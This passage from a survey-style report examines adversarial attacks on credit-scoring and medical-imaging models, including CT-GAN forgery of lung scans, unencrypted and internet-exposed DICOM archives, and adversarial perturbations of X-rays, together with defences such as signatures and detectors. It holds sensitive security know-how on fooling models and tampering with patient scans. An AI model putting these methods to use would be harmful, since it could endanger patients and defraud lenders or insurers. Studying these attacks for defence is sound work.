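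A real lender would probably lose much less. The model approved 83.9% of good borrowers both on clean data and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which suggests that these attacks altered only the defaulters' applications. The losses above therefore depend on every future defaulter cheating, and doing so in the best direction, but many people who default did not expect to when they applied.

The changes were also large. The researchers scaled each entry to run from 0 to 1 across its range and set ε at 0.1, so an altered income moves by a tenth of the range. They removed implausible values first, so the size of the change in dollars depends on which incomes they kept. If the highest remaining income was $250,000, for example, the attack adds $25,000 to everyone's pay. The median income in the data was $64,000, and a lender who checked an applicant's payslip would catch an exaggeration that large.

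Even so, the undefended model caught 86% as many defaulters under the FGSM attack as on clean data. Under DeepFool, which has no fixed limit on how much it can change the inputs, it caught 74% as many. The model probably relies mostly on entries that an applicant cannot change.

### Why the defended model did better under attack

The transformer trained on FGSM scored 0.980 on attacked applications, well above the ordinary version's 0.905 on honest ones, even though an attack should make prediction harder. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the entries by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. If the attacks changed only defaulters' entries, the shift itself is a sign of default. A real lender would get a much weaker signal, because people exaggerate by different amounts and some who exaggerate still repay.

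The logistic regression results point to a second problem. After FGSM training, this model caught 71.0% of defaulters on clean data and 86.8% under FGSM. The rate could not have risen if the attacker had used the defended model's own weights. In a weighted sum, FGSM moves every changeable entry in the direction that lowers the default score, so each attacked defaulter would look safer. The test attacks almost certainly came from another model, most likely the undefended one. If so, the high scores measure how well the defended model handles an attacker who studied the lender's old model and didn't know it had been replaced.

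FGSM training also reduced the share of defaulters the transformer caught on ordinary, unaltered applications from 75.9% to 68.4%, so it missed about 900 more in a test round. Overall accuracy rose because the model approved more good borrowers, and the AUC barely changed. The researchers call the trade-off limited, which is fair for how well the model ranks applicants. A lender could recover most of the difference by adjusting its cut-off, but one that swapped the models without doing so would approve more bad loans.

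*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports a small experiment with adversarial training, a defence that generates new attacks throughout training. Before the defence was applied, a PGD attack with ε = 0.05 cut a neural network's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. After adversarial training, the AUC was 0.743 on clean data and 0.666 under attack, so the attack still lowered it by 0.077. Baviskar describes the defence more favourably, as recovering much of what the model had lost. The experiment used one small network and an unnamed credit dataset, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that adversarial training makes a credit model safe.

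The same paper reports that the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. This figure is a poor guide to what a lender would lose, because the borrowers and their repayments did not change. The increase comes from altered inputs and predictions rather than additional unpaid loans.

### What an applicant would need to know

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all need white-box access, and lenders do not publish their models' weights. This matters less for a simple model like logistic regression, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, and in a weighted sum the signs are the same for every applicant. Most people can guess that a higher income and a less heavily used card will help, so a borrower can work out much of what the attack needs without any mathematics. The best direction is harder to guess for the neural network and the transformer, since it can differ from one applicant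 to the next.

Randomly changing answers with salt-and-pepper noise got only about 250 more defaulters past the logistic regression, while the model rejected about 1,600 more good borrowers. A lender with mistyped or corrupted data would have the same problem without an attacker.

Lenders' checks are a bigger obstacle to these applicants than secrecy. Niewzwaag and colleagues treat income, debt ratio, card balance and card use as self-reported, but lenders commonly take the card figures from a credit bureau. An applicant therefore cannot simply type in a lower balance, and paying one down takes money. Income, which also affects the debt ratio, is the main figure a lender may accept without checking. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are simplified and leave out verification and borrowers' incentives. They recommend plausibility checks and outside sources alongside adversarial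 training.

### Whether the clean scores are too good

An AUC of 0.90 is high for consumer credit. When the same team repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another US platform, the three models scored between 0.70 and 0.71 on clean data. This gap may mean that the Lending Club models used information a lender would not have when someone applies.

The inputs included the interest rate and Lending Club's own sub-grade for the loan. The company sets both after assessing the applicant, so a model making the first decision could not use them. They would also change if the applicant claimed a higher income, but the benchmark kept them fixed. However, the Prosper data also included that platform's own ratings, and the models still reached only about 0.70, so the sub-grade probably does not explain the difference.

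The zip code is a more likely cause of the high scores. They disappeared in the Prosper version, where the researchers had to use the borrower's state instead. This is only a suspicion, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including size. Retraining the Lending Club models without zip codes would show whether it is correct.

On Prosper, the neural network's score fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, not far above chance. If real credit models are closer to Prosper's, the Lending Club figures may understate the danger from an attacker who can actually make these changes. After training on FGSM examples, the Prosper network scored 0.811 under attack, again above its clean score, so the doubts about the defence apply here too.

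A second paper from December 2025, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), reports that attacks on Lending Club models reduced the AUC nearly twice as much in periods of market stress. Before any attack, those models had an AUC of 1.0000. No lender can rank future borrowers perfectly, so the inputs probably included leaked information, recorded after the loans had succeeded or failed. Baviskar attributes the score to how separable the sampled features were. The result on market stress is not usable until someone repeats the test with only the data available at application.

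### Paying people in Kenya to game a rule

The best evidence on how applicants decide whether a change is worth the trouble is a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). None of the earlier experiments involved applicants making that decision. Lenders in Kenya and many other developing countries offer small loans based on how people use their phones, because records of calls and texts can help predict repayment. The paper reports that gaming these lending systems has become common as borrowers learn which habits raise their limits. In one survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts.

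Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards based on it, and recruited 1,557 people to use it. The online appendix to their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describes the procedure. Participants installed the app at a research centre in Nairobi and received a new, randomly chosen challenge each week. In control weeks they got 50 shillings, about 50 US cents, for doing nothing differently. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent after 6pm, up to 1,000 shillings. Some challenges deducted money instead. By varying the rates, the team could measure how much people would change each habit for a given reward.

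The last phase was closer to credit scoring. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income, or that they were intelligent. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the exact formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how calls and texts would change the payment. Nobody who had seen the formula for a challenge later received the version that hid it, because they would have remembered the formula.

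### Building a rule that expects gaming

Björkegren and colleagues assume that a small change in behaviour is cheap and that each further change costs more. If someone naturally sends x₀ texts a week, moving to x texts costs them ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard the habit is to change. If the rule pays b for each text, they gain most by choosing

x = x₀ + b/c

People change their behaviour more when the reward is higher and less when the change takes more effort. The full model covers many behaviours at once and lets some people be better at gaming than others. If everyone could game equally well, all the scores would move together and the ranking would stay the same, although people would waste effort. The ranking gets worse when a skilled gamer overtakes someone who is a better risk.

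The measured costs of changing behavior varied widely. The cost was 0.035 US cents per text squared for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on someone else calling. The ordinary rule for estimating income, fitted to how people behaved without rewards, subtracted about 0.50 shillings for each text sent and added 0.66 for each call made. A shilling is worth roughly a cent, so the formula predicts that a typical participant who knew this rule would send about 14 fewer texts a week but make only one or two more calls.

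For the robust rule, the researchers choose the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them, even if other weights fit the original data better. For income, this cut the penalty on texts by four-fifths, to 0.10 shillings, and the reward for calls by only a fifth, to 0.53.

In the 2020 version of the study, telling participants the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average and of robust rules by about 8%. The 2026 appendix reports errors for the income rule as predicted by the team's model of behaviour. Disclosure raises the standard rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 and the robust rule's from $3.58 to $3.59, so the robust rule is very slightly worse when nobody knows the formula but clearly better when everyone does. Disclosure made almost no difference to either version of the intelligence rule, so some scores are hard to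 game even without special precautions.

A lender would struggle to run an experiment of this size for every product. The researchers also asked people how much they would change each habit. A robust income rule built from those answers had a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure, so the survey gave about four-fifths of the benefit.

The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with an example chosen to show how badly it can go. An ordinary rule's average squared error rose from 0.27 before people reacted to 3,961 afterwards. The error fell to 626 after one round of retraining and 4.4 after three, but took about a thousand rounds to come close to the 1.94 that the robust rule achieved immediately. When the simulated lender trained only on the latest round, its rule swung back and forth and never settled. In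 the same example, the robust rule's error was 9.2 if nobody gamed it, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary rule, so a lender that overestimates gaming also makes larger errors. Retraining is even slower in practice, because months pass before a lender learns who has repaid.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular figure about lending. The participants were playing guessing games with about $10 at stake, and nobody had to repay anything. A borrower who wants several hundred dollars has more reason to game the score, but one who lies about income faces risks that no participant did. Each rule also used only a few behaviours, which made it easy to explain and perhaps easier to game than a commercial score.

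### Reasons for refusal

Lenders cannot always keep their models secret. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, as Björkegren and colleagues note, and US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons. A refusal letter might give card balances that are too high for their limits as a reason. For a simple model, this reveals one of the signs that FGSM uses, but not the size of the weight. Most borrowers could have guessed anyway that lower balances help.

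An applicant could learn more from many letters than from one by applying to the same lender repeatedly, or a website could collect letters from thousands of people and work out which entries matter most. The researchers found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score", which shows there is demand for such advice. They also cite a case from Colombia in which local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

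Withholding the reasons for a refusal also has drawbacks, because an applicant who knows them can correct a mistake in the credit file, or pay down a card and become a better borrower. The lender should welcome both. Disclosing a reason does harm only when the applicant can satisfy the rule without becoming more likely to repay, so the choice of inputs matters more than the wording of the refusal letter. Applicants can do little to fake a long repayment record if they learn that the score depends mainly on it, but they may lie about self-reported income unless the lender checks it.

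The Kenya results suggest that a lender that builds its rule this way can disclose it with a fairly small loss of predictive performance. The researchers estimated the loss at less than 8% in their setting, compared with keeping the rule secret.

Competition may still push lenders in the other direction. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, study rules that put less weight on data people can manipulate. Such a rule gives people less reason to manipulate the data, so the data become more reliable. The best response is then to put more weight on them again. An organisation that can commit to its rule can resist this, but in a competitive market, a lender that keeps the weight low may lose good customers to a rival that raises it. They name credit scores as an example, and raise government policy or collusion between lenders as ways to make the decisions more accurate.

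## Altered CT scans and exposed hospital image archives

A CT scan comes from the hospital's own machine, so anyone who wants to falsify it usually has to change the file afterwards. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that software can add lung cancers to scans or remove them well enough to mislead both radiologists and a diagnostic model. The team, from Ben-Gurion University and Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, also tested whether an intruder could reach the scans in a working hospital.

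### How the software fills in part of a scan

The program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that a developer trains against each other. The generator G produces images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. In CT-GAN, the generator receives a small block of a scan with its centre blanked out, written x*, and has to fill the gap. The discriminator sees the blanked block together with either the original, x, or the generator's version, G(x*). In its standard form, the training looks for

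min over G of max over D of: average of log D(x*, x) + average of log(1 − D(x*, G(x*)))

D raises this total by giving real blocks a high probability and filled-in blocks a low one. G lowers it by producing fillings to which D gives a high probability. Because D also sees the surrounding tissue, it can learn to reject a growth that doesn't join up with the lung around it, so G has to learn to match its fillings to that tissue.

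Mirsky and colleagues trained two versions of G on different examples. One was trained on blocks with large nodules, the round growths that can be lung cancer, and it fills every gap with a nodule. The other was trained on blocks with only tiny, harmless nodules, and it replaces a cancer with healthy-looking lung. All the examples came from a free public collection of 888 scans, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

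Simple cutting and pasting is less convincing. The researchers used software to paste real cancers from other patients into ten scans, then showed these to one radiologist, mixed with ten genuine scans of people with cancer. The radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also called three of the genuine scans fake.

### What the radiologists and the model missed

Three radiologists each read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that some had been altered. The researchers had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. Half of the 20 unaltered scans showed cancer. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 read the same scans. The table shows how often the tampering worked.

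| Reader | Cancer added: reader reported cancer | Cancer removed: reader reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans, so the tampering caused almost all the errors in the table. They agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

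By these counts, the removals fooled the radiologists 90% of the time. Mirsky and colleagues give a higher average of 95.8%, probably because they counted nodules rather than patients. They also write that the tampering fooled the model completely, although the model still detected cancer in four of the 30 scans they had tried to remove it from.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The tampering still worked for 70% of added cancers and 90% of removed ones, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 60% and 87%. On either set of figures, the warning helped much more with added cancers than with removed ones. The radiologists identified only 2 of 30 places where the software had removed a cancer, and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 places that it had not altered.

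The test was small, with three fairly junior readers. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed the result because the three agreed closely, but that doesn't show how a specialist with 20 years' experience would have done. The test scans also came from the same public collection as the training scans, so the forgeries might look less natural on images from a different scanner. Radiologists can often compare a scan with an earlier one of the same patient, which would make the disappearance of a large cancer hard to explain.

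Mirsky and colleagues describe CT-GAN as an attack on machine learning, but it falsifies the scan itself, so it is not evasion in the strict sense. A more robust model might resist small changes meant to fool the model rather than the person reading the scan, but it would not help against a falsified scan.

### Where an intruder could reach the scans

Hospitals store and send scans in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which dates from 1993. A DICOM file contains the image and details such as the patient's name, date of birth and type of examination. DICOM also sets the rules for how machines exchange these files. Hospitals keep the files in a central archive called a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS.

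An intruder could alter a scan on the PACS server, where scans are archived, or on its way there from the scanner. The server is usually connected to other departments and sometimes to a web portal, which gives an intruder more ways in. Access to the server or its connection to the scanners exposes every patient's scans, while access to one radiologist's computer exposes only some of them.

With the hospital's permission, the researchers took 30 seconds to hide a small device in a scanner room. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that its images crossed the network in readable form, even over a connection that should have encrypted them. The intrusion therefore worked on equipment in use. Radiologists read forged scans in a separate test, so none received one through the hospital's own system.

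The company that made the PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospital customers do not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some older scanners and archives cannot handle encryption, and some staff assume that a network with no direct internet connection does not need it. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves's analysis for the security company TrendAI, reports that the DICOM standard has offered encryption since 1999, but that its designers similarly assumed a trusted hospital network.

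The standard also makes logging in optional. A server can check the name of the program that contacts it, but programs send these names unencrypted and anyone can copy them. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) installed and tested four archive servers and two viewers from five vendors. None required a login for DICOM connections, and none encrypted the scans it stored or sent.

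### How many archives are open to the internet

Researchers can count exposed archives by contacting every address on the internet and seeing which respond as DICOM servers. An early worldwide search, described in AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem*, found 2,773 unprotected servers, 29% of which were completely open to outside computers.

Greenbone Networks, a German security company, drew wider attention to the problem in 2019. AuntMinnieEurope's *Analysis finds vulnerable PACS servers in Europe* reports the company's first results, and Greenbone's *Unprotected patient data in the Internet* (2019) reports the results of a repeat analysis 60 days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Millions of Medical Imaging Files Freely Accessible on Unprotected Servers* reports a later count by CybelAngel, another security company. Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records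 at Risk*, presented a longer survey by the security firm Aplite. The table lists these results with the two newest counts.

| Date | Source | Method | Open servers | Patient data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2019 | AuntMinnieEurope | Tested 2,300 archives for open access | 590 | 24 million records, 737 million images |
| November 2019 | Greenbone Networks | Repeated the test with better detection | about 547 | 35 million examinations, 1.19 billion images |
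| By 2021 | Infosecurity Magazine | Scanned 4.3 billion addresses | over 2,140 | 45 million images |
| 2023 | Yazdanmehr | Scanned for over six months and queried servers for records | 3,806 | 16.1 million personal and 43.5 million health records |
| November–December 2025 | Huq and Alves | Searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices | 3,627 | Not examined |
| January 2026 | Yaben and colleagues | Scanned the internet three times and removed decoys | 3,979 | Not examined |

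The figure of 547 comes from taking Greenbone's first total, subtracting the 172 systems that had gone offline and adding the 129 new ones.

The counts give no sign that the number of open servers has fallen, but they don't prove a steady rise because each team used a different definition and search method. The two most comparable counts both come from Shodan. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers for their 2019 paper, and Huq and Alves found 3,627 in late 2025. Some of that increase may reflect better coverage by Shodan.

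Internet scans can also count decoys, which are fake medical servers that security researchers set up to watch for intruders. Yaben and colleagues found 6,646 apparent DICOM servers, then discarded 2,625 as decoys or other false results. Some earlier counts did not filter these out and may have been too high. If so, the real number has grown by more than the table suggests.

Countries that took exposed archives offline did not always stay free of the problem. In November 2019 Greenbone reported that Germany and the United Kingdom had taken offline every archive it had identified there, and warned that hospitals were likely to make the same mistake again. Huq and Alves found 138 exposed servers in Germany and 75 in the UK. *Your MRI is Online* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, reports more than 30 UK systems answering on the most common DICOM port alone.

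There is no comparable recent figure for patient records. Greenbone and Aplite queried servers about their contents, but the two newest studies avoided this. Yaben and colleagues did so on ethical grounds, and their scan checked only whether a server would accept a connection from a stranger and answer a simple test message. That is weaker evidence of a leak, since only 1,159 of the 3,806 servers in Aplite's study answered queries about patients. The rest offered only file storage.

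Yazdanmehr also states that fewer than 1% of the servers had effective access controls, but the smallest group in his breakdown, 128 servers, is 3.4% of the total. The conclusion that very few had effective controls still holds.

Many of these servers may not belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals, and others to several clinics. Huq and Alves identified 334 organisations, including universities and government bodies. Much larger totals also count other kinds of systems. For example, the 1.2 million exposed systems in Imaging Technology News' *European Cybersecurity Firm Finds 1+ Million Healthcare Devices, Systems Exposed Online* (2025) include blood test systems and hospital management software.

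### Theft, ransomware and altered scans

Criminals have often attacked hospitals, mostly for money. In ransomware attacks, intruders encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them, often after copying patient records to sell or threaten to publish. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 attacks on Ascension Health, a US hospital group, and Change Healthcare, a payments and data company. Hospitals had to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and go back to paper records. The European Commission reported 309 security incidents in the health sector in 2023.

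Radiology departments depend heavily on their networks, and Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes these departments as particularly vulnerable. Flaws in the archive software add to the risk. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reports that the US regulator recalled a widely used archive product over a security weakness. The recall does not show that anyone exploited the weakness.

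There is much less evidence of malicious changes to scans. Mirsky and colleagues list many possible motives, including insurance fraud, sabotage of research and forcing a politician from office, but neither they nor Yaben and colleagues cite a case in which someone altered a patient's scan to do harm. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an unsigned file may carry no trace of the change.

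Yaben and colleagues also ran two decoy archives for 324 days, up to April 2026. They recorded 15 attempts to list every patient, and each returned all 50 fake records. Twelve of the attempts came from an academic institution that says it scans only for harmless purposes. The decoys were a poor test for tampering because they imitated only part of the DICOM system and an experienced intruder could recognise them.

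Most attackers would probably prefer ransomware to forging scans, because locking an archive puts immediate pressure on the hospital and requires no knowledge of anatomy. Forging a scan makes more sense for someone who wants a particular diagnosis, such as a patient making a false insurance claim. That person has the same kind of motive as a loan applicant who overstates their income, and needs access to only one file.

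### What signatures, encryption and detection can do

A digital signature makes later changes to a file detectable. The scanner computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's viewer recomputes the code and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the check fails. DICOM files can store these signatures, and Mirsky and colleagues call this the best way to detect their attack.

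A signature does not stop an intruder from reading, copying, deleting or locking files. It also fails if the intruder steals the secret key or changes the scan before the scanner signs it, or if the viewer never checks the signature.

Yazdanmehr showed that an attacker with access to an open server could also add a forged image to a patient's existing series instead of changing one already there. The signatures on the original images would remain valid, so the image viewer would also have to reject unsigned additions. He suggests that archives refuse new images for a series after a set time, such as an hour.

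Encryption protects scans from anyone listening on the network, and together with proper identity checks it would block the interception that Mirsky and colleagues carried out. It would not stop an intruder who already controls the archive or the radiologist's computer.

Forgery-detection software could help with old, unsigned scans. *CT-GAN* tested a method that detects altered photographs from the camera's noise pattern. It did not work on the paper's CT scans without adaptation, because a CT scanner calculates its images from raw measurements and the noise looks different. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares machine-learning methods for the task. A detector trained on one program's forgeries may miss another's, just as the credit models trained on one attack often missed others.

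False alarms are a bigger obstacle to routine use. US hospitals and clinics performed about 79 million CT scans in 2016. If someone had altered one in a million, a detector that caught 95% of forgeries and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine scans would have found 75 altered scans and raised about 790,000 false alarms. Checking signatures avoids most of this problem because a file with a valid signature always passes.

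Adoption of digital signatures and encryption appears to be poor. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues knew of suppliers that offered signatures but had not seen a PACS that used them. The later internet surveys measured encryption and access, so they don't show whether signing has become more common. Huq and Alves found only five of 3,627 servers on the port meant for encrypted DICOM traffic, and Yaben and colleagues report that none of the 3,979 servers in their survey used encryption. Servers left open to the internet are likely to be the worst managed, so these figures don't show how many hospitals encrypt their internal traffic.

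Security requirements for medical devices, including what manufacturers must file with regulators, do not ensure that clinics set them up safely. When Yaben and colleagues contacted the vendors, most were sceptical, blamed their customers' settings or refused to acknowledge the weaknesses. When the team scanned again after notifying those affected, fewer than 5% of the changes observed since the previous scan had made a server meaningfully safer.

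## Scans changed to mislead the diagnostic model

An attacker can also leave the disease in a scan and change the image just enough to mislead the model. Unlike a forged CT scan, the altered image is an adversarial example. The attacker may not have to break into an archive, because the person who takes the picture can also alter it.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues gave an early warning in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a short article in *Science*. It draws on experiments that some of them had released the year before.

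### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three models for *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, each to answer a yes-or-no question. The first checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The second checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers started with ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and trained it further on public medical images to make each model.

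The researchers tried two kinds of attack. PGD, the many-step method from the credit experiments, made changes too small for people to see, while the other attack put a visible patch on the image. They calculated the patch over the whole training set, with random positions and rotations, so that one patch would work on any image. For the black-box versions, they prepared the attack on a second model of the same design and then tried it on the first. The table shows how often the models were right.

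| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Every calculated attack left the models doing worse than a coin toss, which would give 50%. The last row is a control that used a patch from an image the model had classified with great confidence. That patch did much less damage, so covering part of the picture explains only a little of the effect. Under white-box PGD the models were also about 100% confident in their wrong answers, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught those errors.

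The black-box attacker still had a lot of help, because the second model had the same design as the first. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this setup is realistic, since most successful medical models of the time started from one of a few standard networks. Even with that help, the skin model kept more than a third of its accuracy under black-box PGD.

These experiments established that a medical model can be highly accurate on ordinary images and fail on almost every image altered to mislead it. The results are now mainly of historical interest. The paper came out only days after the US regulator authorised the first computer-vision system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician.

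### Billing as a motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect the attackers to come from within the health system. Many US doctors earn more when they do more procedures, and insurers use software to look for unjustified claims. Some doctors already tailor their records to that software, choosing accurate billing codes that are more likely to get a claim approved. The website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised members not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It suggested billing instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

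The article then describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a model classifies the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might send in a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could check that the picture shows the right patient, since skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarially altered photograph of the right patient would pass that check.

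An insurer could also alter mildly abnormal retinal images so that the model finds no disease and the insurer avoids paying for surgery. A drug company could alter patients' post-treatment scans to make a trial succeed.

The financial motive is real, and the article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. The article predicted that fraud would move from creative billing to adversarial noise, but it states that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) says that attackers increasingly target diagnostic models in this way but gives no example.

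A dishonest dermatologist would probably start with something simpler, such as taking ten photographs of a mole and submitting the one that the model classifies as malignant. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating an image to a chosen angle can be enough to change a model's classification, and a doctor can hold the camera at any angle. Such fraud would be hard to prove, especially for a borderline mole on which honest specialists disagree.

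Their main proposal is for the camera or scanner to store a short code calculated from each image as soon as it is taken, which would reveal later changes much as a digital signature does. This would expose added noise, but not a well-chosen angle or a patch stuck to the camera lens. The 2018 paper suggests an eye doctor could use such a patch to make every patient test positive.

### Redrawing an X-ray with a text prompt

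*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) makes the changes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. The attack adds some noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray, then has the generator rebuild the picture, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word with no fixed meaning.

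The program shows the rebuilt X-ray to the diagnostic model and calculates how to adjust the prompt's internal representation so that the model moves towards a wrong answer. It then repeats the process. If e is that representation and G the generator, the altered image is

x̃ = G(x, e)

and the attacker searches for an e that makes f(x̃) wrong while keeping x̃ close to x. PGD can move each pixel separately, but this attack can only make changes that the generator is able to draw. The result should therefore look more like a natural X-ray. The attacker still needs white-box access, because the calculation uses the diagnostic model's gradients.

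Pal and colleagues tested three network designs on detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses air, and on detecting 15 chest diseases at once. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task and model | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Text-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
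| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.403 |
| 15 diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| 15 diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| 15 diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

The text-guided attack did the most damage in every row, and its images were the closest to the originals on all three measures of similarity. However, the older attacks look surprisingly weak. In 2018, white-box PGD reduced the AUC of all three models to zero, but here it barely affected the ResNet in the atelectasis test. PGD also did less damage than FGSM, its one-step version, in three of the six rows. Stronger settings for the older attacks might have narrowed the gap, so the results are better evidence that the new attack works than that it is the strongest.

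The new attack also failed on many images. In the atelectasis task, it succeeds when it pushes the model's score to the wrong side of 0.5. If it had succeeded every time, all the diseased lungs would have scored lower than all the healthy ones and the AUC would have been zero, but the AUC was between 0.39 and 0.57.

Simple defences hardly helped. Blurring the attacked images raised the AUC of the 15-disease EfficientNet from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Adversarial training achieved 0.536 when attacked images made up 75% of the adversarial mix, which is still close to chance and far below the 0.799 on unaltered X-rays.

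### Why medical models seemed easier to fool

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that attacks on medical images needed smaller changes than attacks on ordinary photographs. They give two main reasons. First, some medical images are full of fine biological texture, which creates many regions where a slight change in brightness greatly affects the model's output. Second, the networks were designed to sort huge collections of varied photographs, so they are too large for a narrower medical task and can learn rules under which the answer changes abruptly between very similar images.

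Ma and colleagues consider network size the more important reason. It would also be the more useful one to developers, who can choose a smaller network but cannot change the texture of a retina.

The 2026 X-ray results make it harder to accept either reason as a full explanation. FGSM lowered the ResNet's AUC by only 0.02 in the atelectasis task but by 0.26 in the 15-disease task. Both tasks used chest X-rays and the same type of network, so neither texture nor network design can account for most of that difference. The number of diseases, the training or the attack settings must also matter. In the atelectasis task, FGSM lowered the DenseNet's AUC by 0.29, compared with 0.02 for the ResNet, so texture does not explain the gap between those models.

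This does not refute Ma and colleagues, because they compared medical images with ordinary photographs rather than one X-ray task with another. A more direct test of their second reason would be to train a small and a large version of one network on the same scans and measure how much the scans can be changed before each version misclassifies them. The 2018 experiments cannot settle the question because white-box PGD succeeded on every image in all three tasks, so there was no difference between the tasks to explain.

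### Detecting an attacked scan

Ma and colleagues also found that attacked medical images are easy to detect. Simple detectors that used the classifier's internal values for each image reached an AUC above 0.98 on retinal, chest and skin images. An attack changes the whole image, including areas far from any disease, so these values differ from those of normal scans. The attacks tested, including FGSM and PGD, were designed to fool the classifier but not to evade a detector.

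Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska propose a method that needs no additional model. The software adds a little random noise to the scan, asks the model for a new prediction and compares it with the first. It does this eight times and takes the median. Let t be the change in prediction that noise causes on clean images. The software raises an alarm if the change for a new scan is larger than

θ = 2 × standard deviation of t

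The method works because many attacks use a small, carefully calculated change to move the image only just across the line between two diagnoses, and random noise tends to move it back.

The detector needs a network whose answers change sharply over short distances, which is also the property that Ma and colleagues blame for making medical models easy to attack. It would detect nothing in the weighted-sum example from the start of the report. There, an attack that moved each pixel by 0.01 lowered the total by about 2.6, but random noise three times as strong would typically change that total by only about 0.015, because the ups and downs cancel out.

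The researchers tested the method on three public datasets: 5,856 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, 7,023 brain MRI images and 3,200 retinal photographs. They trained three models on each dataset and attacked them with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and BIM, another many-step version of FGSM. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The paper's headline figure of 99.8% comes from the best combination, DeepFool on brain MRI images. The worst combination, FGSM on retinal photographs, had a rate of 81.7%.

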